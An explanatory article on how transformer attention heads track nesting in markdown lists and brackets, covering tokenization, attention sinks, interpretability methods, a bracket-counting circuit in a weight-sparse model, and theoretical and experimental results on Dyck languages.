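# How transformer attention heads encode document structure such as list nesting

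## What attention heads do and what nesting means in a string of tokens

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) counts 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and 1,024 in CodeLlama-7b, a model for program code.

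Documents have structure beyond word order, such as a list inside an item of another list, or smaller sections inside a section under a heading. To continue such a text correctly, a model must either indent again or return to the outer list after an item in a sublist, and it must close three brackets where three are open. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, have asked whether individual attention heads track this nesting, working mostly with brackets and code. No published study seems to have measured, head by head, how a model tracks depth in a markdown list, although chat models write most of their lists in markdown.

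### A nested list as text and as tokens

Markdown is a plain text format in which hyphens, numbers and indentation stand for lists. Here is a short one with two levels:

```
- fruit
  - apple
  - pear
- drinks
  - tea
```

A person sees the levels at a glance because some lines start further to the right. A model receives the text as a sequence of numbers. A tokenizer, a separate program with a fixed vocabulary, produces this sequence by cutting the characters into tokens and giving each one a number. Many tokenizers start by cutting the text into pieces with a fixed pattern. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) prints several of these patterns, and the one for GPT-4 divides the list above into seventeen pieces. In the next display, ␣ stands for a space and ⏎ for a newline. The display is split into rows for readability, but the model gets one unbroken sequence.

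```
 1  -      2  ␣fruit    3  ⏎
 4  ␣      5  ␣-        6  ␣apple    7  ⏎
 8  ␣      9  ␣-       10  ␣pear    11  ⏎
12  -     13  ␣drinks  14  ⏎
15  ␣     16  ␣-       17  ␣tea
```

If every piece has its own entry in the vocabulary, as common words usually do, these are also the tokens.

The tokenizer makes one of the two spaces before "apple" its own token and merges the other with the hyphen. Token 5 (␣-) and token 12 (-) are therefore different vocabulary entries, though a reader would call both of them a bullet. An item one level deeper, indented by four spaces, would become a run of three spaces followed by the same ␣-. Whitespace alone therefore reveals a good deal about depth, and any test on markdown lists has to account for this confound.

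Other tokenizers split the text differently. The GPT-2 pattern puts the newline and the first space into one piece. The tokenizer of the open language model described in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) has a single token for every run of up to 24 spaces, so it can encode both spaces of the indentation as one token. Pythia, a family of open models common in interpretability work, uses the same tokenizer, according to *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025). Llama 3 and Mistral v3 share the GPT-4 pattern, according to code comments in *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a third-party library on docs.rs. Qwen2's pattern is the same except that it splits numbers into single digits, so the tenth item of a numbered list starts with two number tokens, while the GPT-4 pattern keeps "10" in one piece.

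These choices affect what a model can do. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with the same architecture, training data and starting point but different tokenizers, and found notable differences in performance on standard benchmarks. As an extreme case, they mention that the tokenizer of T5, an older Google model, cannot represent curly braces, which makes it a poor fit for many programming languages. A result about how an attention head handles indentation in one model may therefore not carry over to another, because the tokens the head attends to do not exist in the other model.

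### When an item belongs to its parent

John Gruber's original description of Markdown did not specify exactly how far to indent a sublist, and programs that display Markdown came to disagree about it. *CommonMark Spec* (MacFarlane, 2024) gives an unambiguous rule. A later block belongs to a list item if it is indented at least W + N spaces from the start of the item's marker, where W is the width of the marker and N is the number of spaces after it, from one to four.

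In "- fruit", the marker is one character wide and one space follows it, so "apple" needs two spaces before it to nest under "fruit". With only one space, it would look slightly indented but still be a sibling of "fruit". Under an item that begins with "10)", the marker is three characters wide, so a sublist needs four spaces. With three, it becomes a separate list at the outer level. A list marker can have at most three spaces in front of it beyond what its container requires. With four, the line becomes either a continuation of the paragraph above or a block of code.

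Depth in markdown therefore depends on more than the number of leading spaces. Two spaces are enough to open a sublist under a hyphen but not under "10)". A parser has to track which items are open and how much indentation each requires. MacFarlane explains that the reference implementations store the document as a tree of blocks. For each new line, they walk down from the root through the open blocks and test whether the line meets each block's condition for staying open.

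A bracket is closed by a specific character, but a markdown list closes only when a later line doesn't fit inside it. At token 11, the newline after "pear", the sublist is still open. If a space comes next, the text probably continues inside the sublist; if a bare hyphen comes next, the text has returned to the outer list. The model has to assign a probability to both before the next token appears.

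### Depth, innermost element, boundary and index

It is easy to run four quantities together when describing such a list.

*Nesting depth* is the number of lists open at a given position. The *innermost open element* is the most recently opened list that is still open. (For brackets, it is also called the top of the stack, a stack being a pile from which the top item is always taken first.) An *item boundary* is a position where a new item starts, marked here at the bullet. The *index* of an item is its place in its own list, counting from one.

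| | Token 10, "pear" | Token 12, the bullet before "drinks" | Token 17, "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Innermost open list | the list under "fruit", opened at token 5 | the outer list, opened at token 1 | the list under "drinks", opened at token 16 |
| Item boundary | no | yes | no |
| Index in its list | 2 | 2 | 1 |

"Pear" and "tea" have the same depth but are in different lists, so a head that only counts levels cannot distinguish them. "Pear" and the bullet before "drinks" have the same index at different depths. A head that responds to bullets would detect every item boundary in this text, but not an item's depth, its index or which list it belongs to.

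A model also has to remember less to track depth than to track the innermost element. Depth needs only a counter that goes up when a list or bracket opens and down when it closes. A counter isn't enough to choose the right closing bracket when there are several kinds, as in most of the bracket strings that researchers take from the Dyck languages (sets of correctly nested strings), because the choice depends on the kind of the innermost bracket still open.

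CommonMark takes a numbered list's starting number from the first item and ignores the numbers of all the others, so a list typed as 1, 1, 1 is valid and displays as 1, 2, 3. A head that copies the last numeral in the text, or helps add one to it, is following the numeral. Ordinary lists can't show whether the head also represents the item's place in the list, because the numeral and the place match.

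### One attention head, with numbers

At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding vector. Every attention head and every MLP, the feed-forward part of a layer that works on each position separately, then adds its output to the stream. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the residual stream after a layer as the sum of the embedding and all layer outputs up to that point. Only attention heads move information between positions.

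To do its part, a head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value, all much shorter than the residual stream itself. The query at the current position *i* meets the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}\qquad\qquad x_i\leftarrow x_i+\Big(\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O$$

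The left-hand formula is the softmax, which turns the products of the query and keys into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern, and *d* is the length of the query. In the right-hand formula, the head takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by a fourth matrix, W_O, to match the width of the residual stream, and adds the result to the vector *x* at position *i*.

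This example uses the first four tokens of the shopping list and a made-up head at token 4, the space that begins the second line. The head's query is (2, 0). The first number in each value vector is 1 for a list marker, and the second is 1 for a newline. The example leaves out the division by √d.

| Token | Key | Query · key | exp | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, - | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 | (1, 0) |
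| 2, ␣fruit | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | (0, 0) |
| 3, ⏎ | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 | (0, 1) |
| 4, ␣ | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | (0, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is (0.61, 0.22), which the head adds to the residual stream at token 4. Although that token is only a space, the residual stream there now gives later layers a strong sign that a list marker came before it.

Queries and keys determine which tokens the head reads from, while values and W_O determine what it writes. A plot of an attention pattern shows only the weights, so a head that gives a bullet a weight of 0.61 might be copying the fact that it is a bullet, its position, or nothing important.

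Suppose now that the query is (0, 0). All four products are zero, so every token gets a weight of 0.25 and the output is (0.25, 0.25), the average of the values. The first number is now the share of list markers among the tokens so far, one in four. At the end of the full list it would be five in seventeen, or 0.29. A head that spreads its attention evenly outputs the number of list markers divided by the length of the text, so a single marker among forty tokens would give only 0.025. To recover the count, the model needs to get the length from somewhere else. Trained models do contain heads that spread their attention evenly, such as the "Constant Head" listed by Zheng and colleagues, which distributes its attention equally over the options of a multiple-choice question.

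### Where attention goes when there is nothing to read

A head's attention weights sum to one, so it must always attend to something. In trained models, the excess weight goes to positions called attention sinks, most often the first token of the text, whatever that token is. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key vector is unusually short, but points in so nearly the same direction as the queries that their dot products are still high. The first token's value vector is also unusually short, so a head can place most of its attention there and add very little to the residual stream.

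If we put such a sink in front of the four tokens above, with a query-key product of 4 and a value of (0, 0), it takes 82 percent of the weight, and the head's output shrinks from (0.61, 0.22) to (0.11, 0.04). The bullet still gets nearly three times as much weight as the newline. Someone glancing at the attention pattern would see most of the weight on the first token and might well discard the head, though it does the same job as before at less than a fifth of the strength.

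The first token suits this role because a transformer reads tokens in order. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can attend to the first token, while no other token can alter it through attention. Some models have a dedicated slot instead. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues from theory and experiments that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each round of attention blends the vectors of different positions, and too much blending would make them hard to tell apart. A head that attends to a sink leaves the current vector nearly unchanged.

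That account may be incomplete. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, reports the view that the sink is an implicit "no-op", a step that does nothing, but also cites a recent analysis in which the sink carries structured information about the whole input and shapes the output. Attention to the first token may therefore not all be idle. Published pictures can also hide this attention. Rai and colleagues left the beginning-of-text token out of their display of a CodeLlama head, even though the head put most of its attention there.

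### Information that is present and information that the model uses

If a head's attention pattern follows the structure of a list, the head is worth studying more closely. Researchers mostly use five methods to do this.

A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a quantity, such as depth, from a model's activations (the intermediate vectors it computes). If the probe succeeds on texts outside its training data, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe could work out the depth of many list items from a trace of the whitespace token in the activations, even if the rest of the network does not use that trace.

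*Ablation* replaces a component's output with zero or with an average over many texts, and measures how the predictions change. If the model starts to indent items wrongly without a certain head, it was using something that the head supplied. However, an output of zero may be unlike anything the later layers received in training, which can itself cause errors. Other heads may also compensate for the missing one, so an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that the head did nothing.

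*Attention knockout* is narrower. It blocks a head from attending to one chosen position, usually by setting that query-key product to minus infinity before the softmax. If the prediction changes, the model was relying on that link between two positions. However, the softmax redistributes the blocked weight to the other positions, which could cause part of the change. In the worked example, blocking the bullet at token 1 would raise the weight of the newline from 0.22 to 0.58.

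*Activation patching* copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. One could take two lists with the same words, one ending inside a sublist and the other at the outer level, and copy a single head's output from one run to the other. If the model then predicts the indentation that fits the source list, the head's output carried information about nesting level and later layers used it. Like ablation, patching shows that the model uses the information, but it reveals more about what that information is because the prediction has to change in a particular direction, not just get worse.

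The *logit lens* converts a component's output into token scores. It multiplies the output by the unembedding matrix, which the model normally applies to the final residual stream to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Rai and colleagues applied it to single heads on a task with closing parentheses, and counted a head as correct on a prompt if it scored the right token at least as high as every wrong candidate. A head's output at the last position is added to the final residual stream, so the logit lens shows which tokens the head directly promotes, though other components may outweigh it. It doesn't measure the head's indirect effect through later heads and MLPs. A head in a middle layer could compute nesting depth and pass it on in a form that doesn't resemble any particular token. That head could score at chance on this test even if the model needed it for the task.

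## Counting the depth of nested Python lists in a sparse transformer

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe a middle-layer head that writes a measure of list depth to the residual stream. A later head reads this measure and helps determine whether the model outputs one closing bracket or two. The researchers traced this circuit (the small set of components and connections that carries out the behaviour) down to single weights. Theirs is probably the most detailed published account of how a language model handles list nesting. The model is unusual, though, because they trained it specifically to be easy to analyse.

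### Why most of the weights are zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero. Each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most seem to have many distinct functions, according to OpenAI's plain-language post about the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). One suspected cause is superposition. A dense network may be approximating a much larger and tidier one by spreading each concept over many channels (single entries of its vectors) and letting the concepts overlap. Anyone tracing list depth through such a network would have to add up many small contributions, mostly from parts of the network that also do something else.

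Gao and colleagues discouraged this spreading by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, in most runs over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, so training favors keeping each concept in one place.

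Apart from this, the models resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers, a residual stream of 2,048 channels and a context of 256 tokens. They were trained on about 35 billion tokens of Python generated by two versions of GPT-4, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive code.

Two details of the design matter for counting brackets. Most of the models have no positional embeddings, so they receive no direct information about where in the text a token stands. The model in the bracket experiment also has a built-in attention sink in every head. This is a learned score *s* that enters the softmax as though it belonged to an extra token with nothing to contribute:

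$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\exp(s)+\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m)}$$

(The formula leaves out the division by √d.) The weights on the real tokens no longer have to sum to one, because the sink receives the rest.

Gao and colleagues found that when the total number of parameters is fixed, a sparser model has smaller circuits but predicts text less well. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

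### Cutting the model down to one task

To find circuits, the researchers wrote twenty small Python tasks in which the next token is one of two candidates. In one task, bracket_counting, the model must close a list. The correct token is a single closing bracket after a flat list such as `x = [a, b, c`, and a token made of two closing brackets after a nested list such as `x = [ [a, b, c`.

A row in the middle of a nested list also ends with a single bracket, which could have made the task ambiguous. But a comma follows such a row, and the tokenizer has a separate token for a closing bracket plus comma, so a bare closing bracket is unlikely to be a correct continuation inside a nested list.

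For each task, an algorithm then deletes as much of the model as it can. A node is one neuron, one channel of a head's query, key or value, or one channel that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. The algorithm gives every node an on-off switch and trains the switches to keep both the error on the task and the number of active nodes low. It uses the same switch settings for every prompt and token position.

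Switching a node off means freezing it at its average value over the training text (mean ablation). This removes only what varies with the input and keeps any constant that the rest of the network relies on.

The researchers usually pruned to a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent on the right token. At the same task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. When the researchers ablated only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

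Because a small circuit can still be incomprehensible, Gao and colleagues worked through three by hand, including the one for bracket counting. They spent about a day on each and used activation patching to test their interpretations of individual nodes. They chose circuits that looked simple, so their result is weak evidence of how readable a typical circuit is.

### From the opening bracket to the prediction

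The circuit starts with the token embedding. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to channels 759, 826 and 1711 of the residual stream, which mark that position as a bracket. The circuit doesn't use the embedding of the last token before the prediction.

Head 125 in layer 2 (the third layer, since the paper numbers layers from zero) does the counting. It adds the three marked channels into one channel of its value vector, and that channel is active at every opening bracket. The head's query is nearly zero and its keys are the same throughout the text, so it spreads its attention evenly. Like the head with a zero query in the shopping-list example, it writes an average, which in this case is the number of opening brackets so far divided by the number of tokens so far.

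The head writes the result to channel 1249 of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues call it the list depth, encoded in the size of the activation. A plot of the head's attention pattern would not show the depth, because the information about brackets is all in the values.

Head 80 in layer 4 turns the continuously varying average into a sharper distinction between the two possible output tokens. It reads the average from channel 1249 into its query, so a higher average produces larger query-key products, while the score of its attention sink stays fixed. In a flat list, the products fall well below the sink's score and the head writes almost nothing. In a nested list, they rise well above it, and the head writes a positive value to channel 1079, which raises the probability of the double bracket.

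Some invented numbers show how abrupt this can be. Suppose that the query-key product at every token is 100 times the average and that the sink's score is 17. A flat list ten tokens into the text has an average of 0.1, so ten products of 10 compete with the sink:

$$\frac{10\,e^{10}}{10\,e^{10}+e^{17}}\approx 0.009$$

The real tokens get under 1 percent of the attention. With two opening brackets in ten tokens, the average is 0.2, the products are 20, and the real tokens get 99.5 percent. Doubling the average from 0.1 to 0.2 moves the head from almost fully off to almost fully on. Which real token head 80 attends to matters little in this example, because the signal is how much of its attention goes to real tokens instead of the sink.

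### Length can pass for depth

The average depends on the total number of tokens as well as the number of opening brackets, so one opening bracket in five tokens gives 0.2, and so do two in ten. The table shows the results for the invented head from above on five short texts, with every word, letter, bracket, comma, hash sign and newline counted as one token.

| Text so far | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Attention that leaves the sink | Brackets predicted | Brackets needed |
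|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x = [a, b, c, d` | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.9% | one | one |
| `return [ [a, b, c, d` | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 99.5% | two | two |
| `return [a, b` | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 99.0% | two | one |
| `return [ [a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h, i` | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.8% | one | two |
| `# [` and on the next line `return [a, b, c` | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 99.5% | two | one |

The invented head is right on the two lists of matching length and wrong on the other three texts. No other threshold would rescue it. If the head switches on when the average exceeds *t*, it handles both kinds of list correctly at a length of *n* tokens only where

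$$\frac{1}{n}<t<\frac{2}{n},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{1}{t}<n<\frac{2}{t}.$$

The longest list it can handle is thus at most twice as long as the shortest. A threshold of 0.15 works for lists of 7 to 13 tokens.

A real model could do better if something besides the list's tokens added to the denominator. If the sink of the counting head received as much attention as fifty ordinary tokens, the output would be the number of brackets divided by *n* + 50, and a threshold of 0.015 would work from 17 to 83 tokens. Other code in front of the list would have a similar effect. Gao and colleagues describe head 125 as a plain average, without a term for the sink. However, in their plot for nested lists of up to about 70 elements, channel 1249 falls only from somewhere below 0.28 to about 0.1. It should fall much more steeply if the list's tokens alone made up the denominator, so something else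 probably adds to the denominator in the real circuit.

Gao and colleagues used their account of the circuit to find two inputs that should make the model fail. In one, they put a comment containing an unmatched opening bracket on the line above a flat list of five numbers. A Python interpreter ignores comments, but head 125 averages over them like any other text. The extra bracket raised the average, and the model closed the flat list with two brackets.

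The other failure, called context dilution, comes from length. As a nested list got longer, the value in channel 1249 shrank and the probability of the double bracket fell with it, until a single bracket became more likely. This happened in the full model, before any pruning, which is good evidence for the account because a circuit that existed only in the pruned version would not be expected to predict a mistake in the original.

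Gao and colleagues report in a later version of the paper that the same attack also worked on dense models of similar capability, and they conclude that the weakness isn't specific to sparse training. That seems right about the behaviour, but the dense models may produce it by a different mechanism. A dense model might have a head that attends to the matching opening bracket instead of averaging, and that attention could also weaken as the bracket gets farther away. The training data could be responsible too, if very long lists in Python code are usually flat.

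Adding filler before the list instead of inside it could distinguish these, because it would lower the average just as much but leave the distance to the opening bracket unchanged. Gao and colleagues don't report such a test, and they mention the dense models only in connection with dilution, not with the misleading comment.

### The missing closing bracket

Tracking depth requires counting up at opening brackets and down at closing ones, but the circuit that Gao and colleagues describe only counts up. In their table of tasks, closing brackets appear only as the two possible answers, and the appendix with further details of this circuit describes redundant components but no detector for closing brackets.

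If nothing subtracts for closing brackets, channel 1249 will stop matching the depth as soon as a list closes. In `x = [ [a, b], [c`, the depth drops from two to one when the first row ends, but the number of opening brackets stays at two. When the second row starts, the depth returns to two, but three brackets have now opened. This mismatch doesn't hurt the model on bracket_counting, because each finished row adds an opening bracket, which raises the average, and a list with finished rows is nested.

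The published account implies that the model should also make errors when a file contains a few complete flat lists followed by a new flat list. Such a file has many opening brackets but a depth of only one, so the model should tend to close the new list twice. Gao and colleagues describe the misleading brackets as unmatched, and they report no test with complete lists.

However, in discussing non-binary activations, the paper mentions a node in the bracket circuit with three distinct values, for positions outside a list, inside a single list and inside a doubly nested one. The node would need something to cancel the opening bracket in order to return to its "outside" value after a list ends, unless "outside" means only the text before the first list. The paper doesn't settle this. On the evidence so far, channel 1249 is most safely described as holding the density of opening brackets, which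 is a proxy for nesting depth on this task. It carries no information about which list is the innermost open one or where an item begins.

### How much of the network takes part

The simplified diagram of the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, which is very small for a computation of this kind. But the channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the network, so they also take part in other computations. The account also leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in the last MLP, which have another 1,217 edges.

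For comparison, the components that match a closing quotation mark to the opening one have only 41 edges, 9 of which belong to the quotation circuit. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find this circuit without knowing the task in advance, but doubt that this would work for the bracket circuit.

The omitted parts of layer 3 are relevant to whether a single head tracks depth. Head 85 in that layer does essentially the same computation as head 125, and another head copies channel 1249. Together, these two heads amplify the value that layer 2 has already written.

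The researchers removed layer 3 from their description and scaled up the output of head 125 to compensate. To test this simplification, they replaced what layer 3 writes to channel 1249 with a linear function of what layer 2 writes there. The model's loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 nats per token (nats are the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms), compared with 0.004 when they set layer 3's contribution to zero. Most of what layer 3 adds to this channel is therefore a copy of what layer 2 writes there, though apparently not quite all.

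Ablating head 125 alone might have only a modest effect, because head 85 would still count nesting depth. It is more accurate to say that the model has a depth channel that several heads write to.

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense one of similar capability. The researchers had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match frontier models.

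The researchers tried to connect sparse and dense models by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They did this for quotation marks and for the colon at the end of a line, but not for list depth. It is unknown whether a dense model has anything like channel 1249.

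The paper also acknowledges that mean ablation, which fixes a node at its average value, is an imperfect test. Causal scrubbing is stricter because it requires the result to stay the same when a supposedly irrelevant node takes any value it has in ordinary text. In early experiments, the circuits did much worse on this test than under mean ablation.

### Doubts about pruned circuits

Drori tested the pruning method further in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), training new sparse models on short stories and pruning them on three language tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. The central result mostly held up. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, though on one task only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was slight. Drori also found that the pruned circuits often did not do what the original models had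 done.

One test used a nonsense task the model had never learned, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit with over 95 percent accuracy, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. Pruning may therefore also find the wrong circuit for a behaviour the model did learn.

Another of Drori's examples is worryingly similar to head 125. In the original model, a head attended strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, it spread its attention evenly because pruning had removed all of its query and key channels. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels were active almost only on names. A reader who saw only the pruned model would have wrongly concluded that the original head averaged over tokens.

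Head 125 could be a case of the same thing. Gao and colleagues say that its query is nearly zero and its keys constant, but they don't say whether they measured this before or after pruning. The dilution experiment helps answer this, because channel 1249 shrank with length in the full model too. It doesn't quite exclude a head that attends slightly more to brackets than to other tokens, since that head's output would also shrink in a long list. A head that attended only to brackets is much less likely, because its output would be about the same for one bracket as for two and wouldn't shrink as the list grew.

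There are also reasons to think the bracket circuit is sounder than Drori's examples. Drori mostly set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. More importantly, Gao and colleagues, unlike Drori, tested their circuit on inputs that differed from those used for pruning.

Drori's circuits often failed such a test. Drori pruned a model a hundred times on sentences with one male and one female name. Many of the resulting circuits got nearly all sentences with two names of the same gender wrong, although the original model got 81 percent of them right. The bracket circuit, by contrast, correctly predicted two mistakes that nobody had trained or pruned it to make.

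Other work in 2026 used the same kind of model but didn't study brackets. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for where the removal mattered. They counted a weight as interpretable only if its rule held up on new text. About 15 percent of the nonzero weights they sampled from a sparse code model by Gao and colleagues passed, compared with 1.5 percent or less in two dense models. They sampled only MLP weights, so the result doesn't bear directly on attention heads. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models trained at five levels of sparsity to predict steps in formal proofs, partly to measure how much the level of sparsity itself affects claims about circuits.

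No one seems to have replicated the bracket circuit yet, but OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* provides the weights of the model behind the result and code to run it. Researchers could test whether closing brackets lower the value in channel 1249 by placing a few complete lists before a new flat list. They could also check whether head 125 really averages by looking at its attention weights in the unpruned model.

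## Finding the innermost open bracket in small trained transformers

The circuit in OpenAI's sparse model could work with a rough measure of depth, but with several types of bracket, a model also has to find the innermost open one. Researchers have studied this in tiny transformers trained only on brackets. In some of these models, one head attends almost entirely to the innermost open bracket, and the model cannot choose the right closing bracket without that attention. It is harder to establish whether the same models also use depth.

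### The Dyck languages

The Dyck language Dyck-(k, m) contains all correctly nested strings with k types of bracket and at most m brackets open at once. The string `([]{()})` belongs to Dyck-(3, 3):

| Position | Token | Depth after it | Innermost open bracket | Closing bracket that fits next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | `(` at 1 | `)` |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | `[` at 2 | `]` |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | `(` at 1 | `)` |
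| 4 | `{` | 2 | `{` at 4 | `}` |
| 5 | `(` | 3 | `(` at 5 | `)` |
| 6 | `)` | 2 | `{` at 4 | `}` |
| 7 | `}` | 1 | `(` at 1 | `)` |
| 8 | `)` | 0 | none | none |

The depth is 2 after both token 2 and token 6, but a different closing bracket fits after each, so depth alone does not determine which one is correct. Depth still matters for other predictions. No bracket can open after token 5 because the string has reached its maximum depth, and the string can end only when the depth is 0.

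### What self-attention can do in principle

Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that transformers of a fixed size cannot handle nesting in strings of unlimited length. The cleanest version of the result assumes hard attention, in which a head reads only from the position with the highest score. No transformer of this kind can distinguish balanced from unbalanced strings at every length, even with a single type of bracket.

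The proof fills a small share of the positions with symbols that attract the heads' attention. Hahn showed that, for any given network, this can be done so that the output depends on at most c of the remaining positions, where c doesn't grow with the string's length. For brackets, Hahn starts by setting the first fifth of the string to `(` and the last fifth to `)`, so that the middle can still make the string balanced or unbalanced. If the string is long enough, the output doesn't depend on most of the middle. But flipping any single bracket makes a balanced string unbalanced, so the network must get some strings wrong.

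This argument does not apply to nested strings in which all the opening brackets must come before all the closing ones, as in `((()))`. A head can attend to any closing bracket in the first half or any opening bracket in the second, and one such bracket is enough to reject the string.

Real transformers use softmax attention, for which the limit depends on more assumptions. As Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) summarise it in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, soft attention cannot predict Dyck strings perfectly if the network's functions have a bounded Lipschitz constant, meaning that a small change in the input can cause only a proportionally small change in the output. Roughly speaking, one bracket among n shifts an average by about 1/n, so its influence shrinks as the string grows.

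Yao and colleagues pointed out that real text rarely nests deeply. Sentences seldom embed one clause in the middle of another more than three levels down. They proved that a two-layer transformer can generate Dyck-(k, m), where m is the maximum nesting depth, for any k and m. The bits of precision it needs grow in proportion to the logarithm of the string's length.

The construction starts with a head that attends evenly to all tokens so far. Its value is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, so at position i it outputs the depth divided by i. The counting head in the sparse model computed a similar average but did not subtract closing brackets.

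The first MLP then removes the division by i, with the help of layer normalization, an operation that rescales the vector at each position to a standard length. The MLP forms two numbers that both contain the factor 1/i, and rescaling cancels it:

$$\Big(\frac{m+2-d}{i},\ \frac{d}{i}\Big)\ \longmapsto\ u=(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta),\qquad \theta=\arctan\frac{d}{m+2-d}$$

Each depth d now has its own direction u, whatever the length of the string. Unlike the circuit in the sparse model, a circuit with this step would not misclassify a long nested list as flat. The step requires the value 1/i, which another head or the position encoding can supply. It also avoids the limit on soft attention, because rescaling can magnify a difference of size 1/n by a factor of n.

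In the second layer, a head at position i gives every position j up to and including i the score

$$s_{ij}=20m^2\,(u_i\cdot u_j)+2\,o_j+\frac{j}{n}$$

where o is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one, and n is the length of the string. The three terms favor positions at the same depth, opening brackets and recent positions. These are the scores at token 6 of the example string, where the depth is 2 and the correct answer is the `{` at position 4:

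| Position | Token | Depth | Depth term | Opening term | Position term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 169.5 | 2 | 0.125 | 171.6 |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | 180 | 2 | 0.25 | 182.25 |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | 169.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 169.9 |
| 4 | `{` | 2 | 180 | 2 | 0.5 | 182.5 |
| 5 | `(` | 3 | 166.2 | 2 | 0.625 | 168.8 |
| 6 | `)` | 2 | 180 | 0 | 0.75 | 180.75 |

Positions 2 and 4 both opened a bracket at depth 2, and the position term gives the later one a higher score. The later one is always the right choice, because a second bracket can open at depth 2 only after the earlier one has closed. The scores are close, so an ordinary softmax would put 51 percent of the attention on position 4 and 40 percent on position 2, whose bracket has already closed. Yao and colleagues therefore treat this head as using hard attention, which a softmax approximates if all the scores are multiplied by a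 large enough factor.

The head copies the bracket type from position 4, and the last MLP turns this into a prediction that allows `}` and, because the depth is still below 3, any opening bracket.

Yao and colleagues also describe a network with m + 1 layers of hard attention that works without this count. Each layer matches the innermost remaining pairs, and later layers ignore them. In the example, the network would match `[]` and `()` first, then `{}`, then the outer pair. Its heads must attend to later positions, which heads in models like GPT-2 cannot do.

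A construction of this kind shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Yao and colleagues trained small transformers with one head per layer on Dyck-(8, 10), using strings of up to 700 tokens. With two or more layers, the models closed almost all brackets correctly on new strings of the same length. On strings of up to 1,400 tokens, only the models that encoded position as a single steadily rising number remained near-perfect. The two standard encodings failed because training had not included the later positions.

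### Blocking the link to the innermost open bracket

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) examined what information such models use. They trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on Dyck-(20, 10), and further models on four harder languages with up to 40 bracket types or a depth of up to 18. Their main measure is long-distance accuracy, the share of closing brackets a model gets right when the opening bracket is at least ten positions earlier. The models trained on Dyck-(20, 10) scored between 98.2 and 100 percent.

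In the harder languages, the second-layer head put over 98 percent of its attention on the innermost open bracket when the model had to close a bracket. Uniform attention would have given that bracket less than 2 percent. The first-layer head spread its attention broadly, as the construction by Yao and colleagues suggests.

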